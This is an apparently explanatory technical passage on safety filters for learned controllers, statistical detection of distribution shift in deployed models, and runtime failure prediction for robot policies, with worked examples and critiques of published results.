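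AutoSafe also learned on a physical cart and pole in three runs, making 50 decisions a second on a small onboard computer. Its protection depends on a sufficiently accurate model of the machine, and blending requires actions that can vary continuously. Even then, averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If the agent would pass an obstacle on the left and the safe controller on the right, the blend may steer straight towards it. The safe controller takes over completely at the boundary, which is meant to prevent a collision in such cases.

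### Leaving safe plans unchanged

Blending alters the agent's action wherever the margin is below 1, even if the action was already safe. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, changes a plan only if its predicted consequences look dangerous.

The controller checks action sequences that a robot policy proposes from camera images. A world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, simulates the plan in blocks of five steps, and another network scores the risk of each block. An alarm occurs if any score exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold allows more risk. Without an alarm, the robot follows the original plan. After an alarm, the controller evaluates 385 alternatives and picks the one closest to the original among those that pass the same test. If none passes, it stops the robot or uses a low-risk alternative.

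The definition of "closest" affects how much an intervention slows the robot. Suppose the plan drives the robot straight at a wall at speed v. The squared distance from the plan is v² for stopping and v² + u² for moving along the wall at speed u, so the controller would always stop. Deng and colleagues add the squared difference in speed. Stopping then scores 2v² and moving along the wall at speed v/2 scores 1.5v², so the robot keeps moving. In mazes, this change to the final choice cut decisions to stand still, excluding fallbacks, from 2.1 to 0.7 per episode. Safe arrivals rose from 72.1% to 75.8%, but violations also rose, from 7.6% to 9.1%.

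Because the alarm and the search use the same risk test, a search that starts from a plan that passes would return that plan. Deng and colleagues confirmed this in 1,968 pairs of runs, in which the controller took exactly the same actions as one that searched at every decision and used 18% to 70% less computing time. It is no safer than the controller that always searches, because both let through a dangerous plan that the risk test misses.

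They measured safe arrivals, meaning runs that reached the goal without a violation, with and without the controller:

| Task | Safe arrivals without | Safe arrivals with | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 75.5% | 88.2% | 21.5% | 2.3% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 8.5% | 50.2% | 84.5% | 37.8% |
| Crossing unfamiliar mazes | 50.0% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 8.6% |
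| Moving a cube | 97.5% | 97.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 75.6% | 75.7% | 16.5% | 15.4% |

Deng and colleagues also report both missed hazards and false alarms, which the ASASC-NS paper does not. In a separate test on the policy's original plans, the controller flagged 44 of 46 dangerous plans and 5 of 82 safe ones in the two-room task, and 74 of 78 dangerous plans and 1 of 50 safe ones in the mazes. For the jointed arm, it flagged all 18 dangerous plans, yet many violations remained in the main experiment. Detecting a dangerous plan helps only if the controller can find a better one, and in the arm task it could search no more than four times per episode.

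The block-pushing task shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. Deng and colleagues first set it at the 98th percentile of the scores of safe plans. The controller then flagged none of the 242 safe plans in the test, but caught only 3.5% of the dangerous alternatives. At the 90th percentile, it caught 96.5% of the dangerous alternatives and flagged 17 safe plans (7%). The lower threshold prevented violations in six runs, but in 139 decisions the search found no acceptable plan, and safe arrivals fell by 1.3 percentage points overall. False alarms did harm here mainly by wasting time, because a robot that stops too often fails to finish.

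Looking further ahead can also cause false alarms. In one cube-moving run, the robot needed only four more steps to reach its goal safely. The controller simulated 25 steps and rejected the plan because later steps left the permitted area, even though the robot would never have carried them out. The robot stalled and did not reach its goal.

The risk test is also vulnerable to distribution shift. Deng and colleagues blurred the camera images in the two-room task without retraining the controller, so the images no longer showed the doorway clearly. The number of searches that found no acceptable plan rose from 25 to 217, and safe arrivals fell to 56.5%, below the 62.0% for the same robot without the controller.

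## Detecting shifts in deployed models and deciding when to act

In Deng and colleagues' test with blurred images, a separate monitor could have detected the change and switched the controller off or flagged the model for retraining. Such a monitor also needs a trigger threshold. Its score is the accumulated evidence of a distribution shift, and its delay is the number of checks between the shift and the alarm. One odd reading is weak evidence, so the monitor needs many checks, during which the unreliable model may already be doing harm.

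### Quickest change detection

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, for factory inspection in 1954. In its usual modern form, it needs two probability distributions for the readings: f₀ before the shift and f₁ after it. At each check t, the monitor updates a running score W:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ln[f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)])

The logarithm is positive when the reading x_t is more probable under the shifted distribution than under the original one. It is negative on average before a shift, so W keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average afterward, so W climbs. The monitor raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold h, and a higher threshold gives fewer and later alarms. Without the floor at zero, W could fall far below zero during a long quiet period and then take longer to reach h after a shift.

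Suppose that readings follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the shift moves their average from 0 to 1. The logarithm is then simply x − 0.5. With h = 4 and a shift just before check 5, a run might look like this:

| Check | Reading x | x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
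| 6 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the sixth reading after the shift. No single reading would justify an alarm, since about 3% of readings are 1.9 or higher even without a shift. With this threshold the average delay is about 8 checks, and false alarms come about 340 checks apart.

Three later results established how good the method is. In 1963 Albert Shiryaev assumed that a shift has the same known probability of starting at each check. The best rule then raises the alarm when the probability that the shift has already happened crosses a threshold, much as in the cost rule for the boy who cried wolf. In 1971 Gary Lorden dropped the assumption of a known probability. He considered all rules that average at least γ checks between false alarms and compared their worst average delay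 over every possible time of the shift and every possible set of readings before it. He proved that CUSUM is the best of these rules as γ becomes large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is the best for every γ, provided that readings are independent and both distributions are known.

Lorden's analysis also gives an approximate law for the delay:

delay ≈ ln γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(f₁/f₀) after the shift. It measures how quickly the readings reveal the new distribution. After the shift, W climbs by about D per check, so it reaches the threshold in about h/D checks. Before the shift, each unit added to h makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer, so h needs to grow only with the logarithm of γ.

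Making the false-alarm limit ten times stricter therefore adds ln 10/D, or 2.3/D, checks to the delay. For bell curves with standard deviation 1, D is half the square of the change in the average:

| Change in the average | D | Delay if γ = 1,000 | Delay if γ = 10,000 | Cost of the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 checks | 18 checks | 4.6 checks |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 checks | 74 checks | 18.4 checks |

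A finer approximation gives delays of 10 and 15 checks in the top row and 31 and 49 in the bottom row. The simple law overstates the delays but gives nearly the right increase when the limit on false alarms is stricter. The stricter limit adds little delay when the shift is large, and about four times as much when the shift is half as large.

f₁ is hard to choose for a deployed model because nobody knows in advance what the next shift will look like, and a wrong guess slows the alarm. If the monitor in the example is designed to detect a change of 1 and the real change is 0.5, W does not rise on average after the shift. It reaches 4 only by chance, which takes about 27 checks instead of 8.

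### Evidence as winnings from a bet

A newer family of methods measures evidence of a shift as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and at each check bets that conditions have changed, at odds that are fair if they have not. Without a shift, the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. Statisticians call a process with this property a test martingale if it starts at 1 and never goes below zero. The gambler can choose the size and kind of each bet using only past readings, so these methods don't require knowing f₁.

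If no shift occurs, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, as Jean Ville showed in 1939. To see why, call this probability q and assume the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ. The successful runs alone contribute at least q/δ to the average final wealth, and no strategy can raise that average above the starting value of 1 when the odds are fair. So q/δ is at most 1, which means q is at most δ. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 1%.

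An e-process is a more general form of evidence. If there is no shift, its expected value is at most 1 under any rule for when to stop looking, and the same 1/δ threshold applies. An expected value of at most 1 at each separate check would not be enough, because an observer who checks repeatedly can stop when the value happens to be high.

The engineer can therefore check the evidence as often as desired without false alarms accumulating, as they would with a fixed false-alarm rate per check. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. CUSUM has a weaker guarantee, because it controls only the average time between false alarms and will eventually raise one. However, a test martingale has no floor to limit its losses, so if its value falls during a long quiet period, it must recover before the alarm can sound.

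### Guessing which image is newer

An early application to robots was *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022), which simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. After each run, a monitor takes one image from that run and one held back from earlier data, shuffles them, and has a neural network guess which is newer. If nothing has changed, the guess is right half the time, however good or bad the network is. If the network keeps guessing correctly, it must have found a difference between old and new images. The monitor keeps training the network as new images arrive, so the network can learn to recognise a change it has not seen before.

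A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, which average to 1. With the threshold at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, and the fastest possible alarm takes 13 correct guesses in a row.

In one test, the monitor detected a camera knocked slightly askew in all 100 trials, after 21.8 runs on average, and raised no alarm in 100 trials with the camera straight. In a separate set of 300 trials without a shift, it raised two false alarms. That is a rate of 0.67%, but with so few trials the true rate could still be above 2%, so the proof is stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than this count. When daylight faded into evening, the monitor detected the change after 14.45 runs on average. An earlier betting method took 161 runs and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials.

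The size of the bet limits which shifts this monitor can detect. With these multipliers, the wealth grows in the long run only if the network guesses right more than 62% of the time, so a shift that allowed 60% accuracy would probably go undetected. With a smaller bet, using multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the monitor would detect it after about 230 runs. As before, this figure is a logarithm divided by a divergence, here ln 100 divided by 0.02, the divergence between a 60% and a 50% success rate.

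Luo and colleagues' monitor takes one image per run, because images from the same run are similar and using several would count the same evidence repeatedly. It therefore cannot stop a run in progress, but it suits slower decisions such as retraining a model or grounding a fleet. In a test with a physical robot that had to dock at a visual target, the researchers covered a little more of the target after each attempt. The alarm came at attempt 21, nine attempts before the robot first failed at attempt 30, though this was a single sequence.

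### Changed inputs and increased risk

Recency prediction detects changes in a model's inputs, whether or not they make its errors more frequent. If a city repaints its buses, a driving model's camera images change, but its braking decisions may be as good as before, and an alarm would lead to needless retraining. Harmful shifts can also go undetected. If drivers become less willing to let others merge, the model's decisions may become dangerous while the images look the same, so a monitor that checks only images would miss the shift.

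Measuring risk requires labels, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome for each case. If labels take 50 checks to arrive, an alarm based on them cannot come sooner than 50 checks after the shift. When a controller intervenes, some labels never arrive, such as whether a car that braked would otherwise have crashed.

Luo and colleagues argue for watching inputs because performance can hold steady until it suddenly collapses. A bolt may loosen for weeks and still do its job until it falls out, and a monitor of task success would not detect the problem before then. This is a good reason to investigate when inputs change, but such a change doesn't establish that the model has become unsafe.

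In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) monitor a model by betting that its expected loss exceeds a limit ε set by the user. Each loss lies between 0 and 1. After each decision, the monitor receives the label, computes the loss z and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where λ is the size of the bet. If the expected loss has never exceeded ε, the probability of an alarm is at most δ. This guarantee requires no assumption about the kind of shift, and successive cases need not be independent.

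With a 10% limit on the error rate and a bet of λ = 20/9, each error multiplies the wealth by 3 and each correct decision multiplies it by 7/9. These multipliers average to 1 when the error rate is 10%. At 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.154 per check, so the wealth reaches 10, the threshold for δ = 0.1, in about 15 checks. This growth rate equals the divergence between error rates of 30% and 10%, so with a well-chosen bet the delay follows the same law as in CUSUM. A threshold of 100 would double the delay to about 30 checks.

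The monitor must choose λ without knowing the new error rate. Timans and colleagues base λ on the average loss so far and bet nothing while that average is below the limit. This avoids betting losses in quiet periods, but a long good record delays the response to a new problem. If the error rate jumps to 30% after 1,000 checks at 5%, betting starts only after another 250 checks, when the overall average passes a 10% limit. Their worst-case bound on the delay likewise grows with the time before the shift. If the average covers just the last 50 checks, betting starts after about 10, but Timans and colleagues warn that a shorter window also makes the monitor more sensitive to misleading runs of data.

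They ran three kinds of test, with ε and δ both at 0.1:

- an image classifier had to flag outliers while the share of foreign images rose in steps;
- a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images had to label land use in the next five years;
- a model of a ship's gas turbine had to predict its condition as the compressor wore out.

In all three tests, raising an alarm when the average loss passed 10% was fast but gave false alarms. The betting monitors stayed within the false-alarm limit but took longer, and the multiplicative bet had the shortest delays among them. The satellite test also shows why a change in inputs is an unreliable proxy for risk. The error rate fell slightly in the second test year, although the images were further in time from the training data, and rose sharply only later.

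The method can monitor many settings of a controller's threshold at once, keeping a separate wealth for each, and discard those whose risk has become too high. If none remain, the model itself needs updating. The false-alarm guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best. The monitor also needs a label after every decision, which is a larger restriction.

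### Choosing a response

An alarm does not tell an operator whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it or stop using it. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose a system that chooses among seven actions, each with a cost in arbitrary units:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Recalibrate the model's confidence | 0.2 |
| Hand uncertain cases to a person or other fallback | 0.3 |
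| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1 |
| Return to an earlier, validated version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each |

The system must wait 400 steps between returns to an earlier version and 800 between retrainings.

At each step, the system compares recent inputs with a reference set, checking for signs such as changes in the model's uncertainty and its internal representation of images. It then estimates the probabilities of four situations: no shift, a change in the inputs, a change in the correct answers, and a change confined to a subgroup. These situations call for different remedies. In simulated shifts, adapting the model to unlabelled data cut the error rate by 7 percentage points when only the inputs had changed, compared with 3 points when the correct answers had changed.

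The system then checks the risk by requesting labels for a few cases picked at random from a recent window of 1,024. It requests 8 labels in quiet periods, 32 when the signs of shift are strong or the risk is close to the limit of 0.20, and 64 when the risk may be over the limit. From these it computes a risk certificate, an upper bound equal to the error rate in the sample plus a margin for sampling error. If the bound is below the limit, the system chooses among the actions that use few resources by weighing each one's expected benefit against the resources it needs. If the bound is above the limit, the system immediately hands cases to the fallback and schedules a return to an earlier version, or retraining if it went back to an earlier version too recently.

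Sixty-four labels cost 3.2 units and retraining costs 12, so getting the labels first is worthwhile if they prevent an unneeded retraining more than about 27% of the time and the fallback keeps the system safe until they arrive. In the main experiments, the labels took 50 steps to arrive.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on a model that detects tumours in tissue images. The images came from one hospital after another, each with its own equipment. Violations are steps when the risk exceeded the limit. The false-intervention rate is the share of steps when the system acted even though the risk was already below the limit.

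| Variant | Total cost | Violations | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 | 5% |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 | 82% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 | 21% |
| Hand off uncertain cases only | 9.8 | 14 | 24 | 160 | 14% |
| Controller without a certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 | 10% |
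| Full, without estimating the type of shift | 23.3 | 4 | 21 | 90 | 17% |
| Full, with a fixed rate of labelling | 24.1 | 2 | 20 | 76 | 21% |
| Full, without the forced fallback | 23.7 | 6 | 20 | 88 | 12% |
| Full, with one sign of shift instead of several | 25.0 | 3 | 24 | 83 | 16% |

On these figures, the forced fallback mainly prevents violations, and directing labels to doubtful periods mainly prevents false interventions. Detection takes about the same time in most variants because the signs of shift need no labels. The pattern was similar on a stream of images that moved between drawings, paintings and photographs. The full controller had 1 violation and a false-intervention rate of 13%, compared with 11 violations and 19% without the certificate. On a stream of artificially altered images, there were no violations and 9% false interventions with the certificate, compared with 8 violations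 and 17% without it.

Having more labels and getting them sooner also helped. Recovery took 54 steps with no label delay; a delay of 100 steps lengthened it to 78 and there was one violation. Cutting the total label budget from 3,000 to 1,000 lengthened recovery from 62 to 86 steps and led to two violations.

### Why the reported results do not add up

The certificate cannot work with the published settings. For n labels and an allowed failure probability δ, its margin is √(ln(π²n²/(6δ))/(2n)), which is 0.30 for 64 labels and δ = 0.05. Even if the model made no errors in the sample, the bound would exceed the limit of 0.20, so the system would hand off cases at every step. Certifying the model even once would take at least 173 error-free labels, and later steps would take more because the algorithm uses a smaller failure probability each time. The margin is wide partly because the formula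 doesn't account for how little error rates near zero vary. For a single check, an exact binomial calculation needs only 14 error-free labels to support a 20% limit with 95% confidence.

Several of the results also conflict with their definitions:

- Recovery time counts the steps from the shift until the risk is back within the limit. A recovery time of 62 steps therefore implies at least 62 violations, but the full controller has none.
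- A system that retrains once every 1,200 steps cannot make unneeded interventions on 21% of steps.
- At 12 units each, a total of 41.5 for scheduled retraining means about three retrainings, and so at least 3,600 steps. Adapting at every step would then cost at least 3,600 units instead of 58.

The experiments must have used settings or measures that differ from the published ones. Buying a few labels before an expensive intervention is a sound idea, but the table is weak evidence of how much it helps.

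Even a working certificate would react slowly, because it covers the average risk over 1,024 past cases, the most recent of which is 50 steps old. If the error rate jumped from 10% to 40%, that average would take about 390 steps to pass 20%. The margin for sampling error would trigger the alarm earlier, but it would also make the bound more cautious in quiet periods.

### When the controller causes the shift

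A controller's decisions can change the data it later receives. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, studies this in power grids. Operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. Simulating every loss takes too long, so they score each one with a quick estimate and skip the full simulation for those below a threshold. If engineers set the threshold using data from before a new controller was introduced, that controller may push the grid into states where the same score means a greater danger of overload.

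Manoharan's method discards the old calibration and, for each decision, fully simulates a random sample of line losses under the controller's current plan. It then picks the highest threshold at which, with 90% confidence, no more than 15% of the skipped losses would cause an overload. Because the sample comes from the conditions the controller has just created, the guarantee holds even if the quick estimate is poor, though the operator must then simulate more cases.

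In one test, when a controller that minimised generating costs replaced one that shared the load proportionally, the percentage of line losses that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. With the old threshold, 16.6% of the losses the operator did not simulate would have caused an overload, slightly over the 15% limit. With fresh audits, the figure was 4.3%, but the operator had to simulate 84% of cases instead of 54%. On a larger grid under stress, the figure was 67% with a threshold set on past data and 1.1% with fresh audits.

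The method requires labels on demand. In the controller test, a full simulation of the grid takes about 12 milliseconds, so the audit can finish before the operator commits to the plan. When the label is an outcome that appears only later, even the newest labeled sample reflects earlier conditions.

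## Robot policies that are stopped before they fail

A robot's run can be judged a success or a failure only when it ends, so a monitor that stops the robot before it fails has to rely on earlier signs. The robots in this section learned by imitation. Engineers recorded people demonstrating a task, then trained a neural network, called the policy, to choose similar actions from camera images and the robot's joint positions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large policy that also takes an instruction in words, such as "place the carrot in the bowl".

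### How a policy drifts into failure

Suppose a robot's gripper stops a centimetre to the left of a cup. The demonstrators seldom did that, so the next camera image differs slightly from the training images, and the next action is likely to be slightly worse. The errors compound until the gripper misses the cup. A change in the surroundings, such as a new tablecloth, can start the same process. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists compounding errors and distribution shift among the things that undermine learned policies after deployment.

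Several signals may precede a failure:

- **Unfamiliar observations** are images or joint positions unlike those in successful runs.
- **Inconsistent actions** occur when the policy produces conflicting plans for the same situation, or changes its plan abruptly from one moment to the next.
- **Internal activations** are the numbers inside the policy's network as it chooses an action. A small additional model can learn which patterns tend to come before a failure.

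Each signal can also appear in a run that succeeds. A policy may succeed despite a new tablecloth, or after wavering between two equally good grasps. Some failures are also hard to detect from the policy's actions. Agia separates erratic failures, in which successive plans are inconsistent, from failures to make progress on the task, and uses a vision-language model to detect the second kind.

An alarm that sounds as a cup slips from a robot's gripper detects a failure already under way. It may prevent further damage, but to save the run, the system must predict the slip while the robot can still correct its grip. Some alarms come too late to do either. If successful runs take 20 seconds and the alarm sounds at 25, a simple timer would work as well. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found this problem in STAC, an earlier method that compares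 the overlapping parts of successive plans. In nearly all their simulated tests, STAC's alarms came, on average, after the average successful run had finished.

### A threshold that changes during the task

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, computes a risk score at each step and compares it with a threshold that varies over the run. Of the several scores they tried, the most consistent came from a network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which tends to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations.

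Normal scores rise and fall during a task. Reaching for a towel looks much the same every time, while folding it varies more. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most variable phase, so it misses odd behaviour in the quiet ones. FAIL-Detect instead uses a time-varying conformal band. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same kind of band and give the calculation, which needs two groups of successful runs, A and B:

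1. At each time step t, average the scores in group A to get μ_t. The spread σ_t is the largest distance from that average at that step, leaving out atypical runs.
2. For each run in group B, compute (score − μ_t)/σ_t at every step and keep the largest value.
3. Choose h so that a fraction 1 − α of those largest values do not exceed it.
4. In a new run, raise the alarm when the score reaches μ_t + hσ_t.

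A higher threshold makes the alarm less likely to go off. Suppose h is 1.5. If the average score is 1 and the spread is 0.2 while the robot reaches for the towel, the threshold is 1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. If the average is 3 and the spread is 1 during folding, the threshold is 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.5. A score of 2 would then set off the alarm during reaching but be normal during folding.

Each run in group B contributes one number, taken from its worst moment. With the usual small-sample correction, α therefore caps the share of successful runs that raise any alarm, as it does for a constant threshold set from each run's maximum, and under the same exchangeability condition.

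The band does not limit how many failures are missed, because no failed runs are used to calculate it. Xu and colleagues did not want to rely on collecting failed runs because failures vary so much. For example, a single policy for putting a square on a peg dropped the square early or late, left it tilted in different ways, or never picked it up.

FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot, using the best score in each test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so a monitor that always or never sounds the alarm gets 50%. Choosing the best score after seeing the results makes FAIL-Detect's figures somewhat optimistic. Many alarms coincided with visible events, such as the square slipping from the gripper, which suggests that FAIL-Detect often detects failures already under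 way.

False alarms exceeded the set limit in some tests on the real robot. In these tests, the researchers crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or replaced a familiar towel with a green one. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, some versions of the monitor flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. But stopping those runs would not help an operator who only needs the towel folded. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions is one remedy, but it requires collecting those runs first.

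### Requiring two detectors to fire

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that combines two signals to ignore harmless novelty.

One detector scores how unfamiliar an observation is. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations, so the detector uses the size of the error as its score.

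The other detector has the policy generate many action sequences for the same observation and measures their entropy, which is how widely they spread over distinct options. Variance would be misleading because it is large when half the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though both plans may be good. If the sequences are sorted into bins, half fall in each of two bins and the entropy is ln 2, about 0.7, however far apart the two routes are. The entropy rises to ln 8, about 2.1, when the sequences are spread evenly over eight bins.

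FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises the alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time. The researchers compared this with an alarm from either detector on three simulated and two real tasks. They also compared three ways of setting the thresholds: a conformal band, a constant set from each run's maximum, and a quantile computed separately at each step.

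| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both detectors | Run maximum | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both detectors | Step quantile | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either detector | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either detector | Run maximum | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either detector | Step quantile | 100% | 95% | 2% |

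The alarm time is a percentage of the maximum run length, averaged over the failures caught. It shows how early in the run the alarm came, but not how long before the failure.

Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, as with the two sensors in the revised MCAS. The trade-off is favourable here. With the step quantile, requiring agreement cuts false alarms from 95% to 35% of successful runs and misses only 9% of failures. Stopping when either detector raises an alarm interrupts almost every run.

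The 91% detection rate comes from the one threshold that the false-alarm guarantee does not cover. The band and the run maximum do have a guarantee, and the permitted false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10%, yet the measured rates were 16% and 13%. Several things could explain the gap:

- The tests included successful runs under altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, while the calibration runs all came from ordinary conditions.
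- The same runs trained the unfamiliarity detector and set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate ones.
- Each real task had only ten calibration runs, and ten runs cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or 9%.

Switching from the band to the step quantile catches 19 more of every 100 failures and interrupts 19 more of every 100 successful runs. If one run in ten fails, successes outnumber failures nine to one, so the switch is worthwhile only if the net benefit of catching a failure is more than nine times the harm of an unneeded stop. The required ratio would be lower if the earlier alarm gave the robot a better chance of recovering.

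The entropy detector alone achieved a balanced accuracy of 74%, with its average alarm at 25% of the maximum run length. FIPER, which adds the observation detector, achieved 78%, but its average alarm came later, at 30%. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so the figures may be optimistic for FIPER and its competitors.

### Learning when a failure begins

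Park and colleagues' system, Hide-and-Seek, learns from both successful and failed runs. Each training run is labeled only as a success or a failure, so the labels don't show when things went wrong. An earlier method, SAFE, treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did everything right until the last few seconds.

Hide-and-Seek uses the policy's internal activations to give each step a score. Training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in each successful one. It also treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. A conformal band then sets the threshold.

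The table shows the balanced accuracy of Hide-and-Seek and the stronger version of SAFE on training tasks and new tasks. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are VLA models.

| Policy and setting | Hide-and-Seek, training tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks | SAFE, training tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 85% | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 89% | 89% | 87% | 80% |
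| π0.5, other simulated tasks | 86% | 71% | 79% | 64% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 97% | 91% | 99% | 80% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 97% | 97% | 78% | 88% |

Hide-and-Seek's advantage is usually larger on new tasks, where a general-purpose robot most needs a monitor. The real-arm results for new tasks come from only 40 runs each. These figures also average over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are high for a robot in regular use. The measured false-alarm rate may have been lower. If the test runs succeeded as often as π0 did overall, the published accuracies for π0 on training tasks imply that about 6% of successful runs had false alarms and about 17% of failures went undetected.

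Park and colleagues also measured alarms against the moment when each failure began. They used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to mark the first irreversible mistake in recordings of failed runs. In a separate check, four people agreed with 91% of the marks, but seeing each mark before judging it may have swayed them. Among the simulated failures that Hide-and-Seek caught, its alarms came before the mark by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length, or about 8 to 31 steps in a 400-step run. On new tasks with OpenVLA, alarms from the stronger version of SAFE came after the mark by 27% of the run's length.

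The choice of threshold affected accuracy with π0 but not with OpenVLA. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the band and a constant threshold set from each run's maximum both gave a balanced accuracy of 83%. With π0, the band gave 89% and the constant threshold gave 70%.

The score can also guide the robot without stopping it. Park and colleagues had π0 generate several action sequences at each decision and carried out the one with the lowest score. This raised π0's success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. A false alarm does little harm here, because the robot still carries out a sequence that the policy generated.

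### Disagreement between copies of a policy

Many recent policies use flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards an action. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of such a policy on the same data in different orders. Their risk score is the difference between the directions in which the two copies would move the noise. The copies should agree in situations that the training data covered well.

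Conformal prediction set the thresholds from 20 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real-world task, with no failed runs. The tests then changed the conditions, for example by moving the camera or placing fruit or a pan in the background. This shows whether a monitor can ignore changes that the policy handles well.

The new score's balanced accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 64% for FAIL-Detect's best score. It raised no false alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for FAIL-Detect's score and 54% for FIPER's unfamiliarity detector. If these percentages average over the same tests, the new score caught about 63% of failures and FAIL-Detect's about 70%, so all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

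More copies improve accuracy but take longer to run. On the real robot, two copies reached 73% accuracy and added 89 milliseconds each time the policy generated actions. Four copies reached 78% but added 251 milliseconds, which delays each alarm. Another version adds random noise to the policy's weights, so it needs no extra training. It reached 68% and added 29 milliseconds.

FIPER's entropy score had a balanced accuracy of 61% in these tests, compared with 74% in the original study. Park and colleagues measured 59% to 67% for the same score on their VLA models. A signal that works for a small policy trained on one task may therefore be much weaker for a large general-purpose one.

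### An accurate ranking with frequent warnings

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, examined OpenVLA's activations on five simulated tasks, with 100 runs per condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They fitted a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates from the activations whether a failure is near, and tested whether the probe scored the last 15 steps before a failure higher than other steps of the same runs.

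One of their measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen step shortly before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen step from any other time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best probe reached 0.972. A score based on how much the policy's actions changed when the image moved slightly reached only 0.496.

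The same probe's AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, was 0.352. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how rare the steps before a failure are. Precision is the share of flagged steps that precede a failure, and recall is the share of steps preceding a failure that the probe flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and a score with no predictive value gets about the base rate, which is the share of all steps that precede a failure.

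Both figures can be right, because a threshold can separate the steps shortly before a failure from other steps well and still have low precision if those steps are rare. Suppose a failed run has 500 steps, of which 16 count as shortly before the failure, a base rate of 3.2%. A threshold that flags 90% of those 16 steps and 5% of the other 484 flags about 14 correctly and 24 wrongly, so its precision is 37%.

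Mahato and Ren trained the probe on runs with the black rectangle. When they shifted the image instead, to imitate camera jitter, AUROC fell to 0.689 and AUPRC to 0.062. They also changed the colours, but this caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

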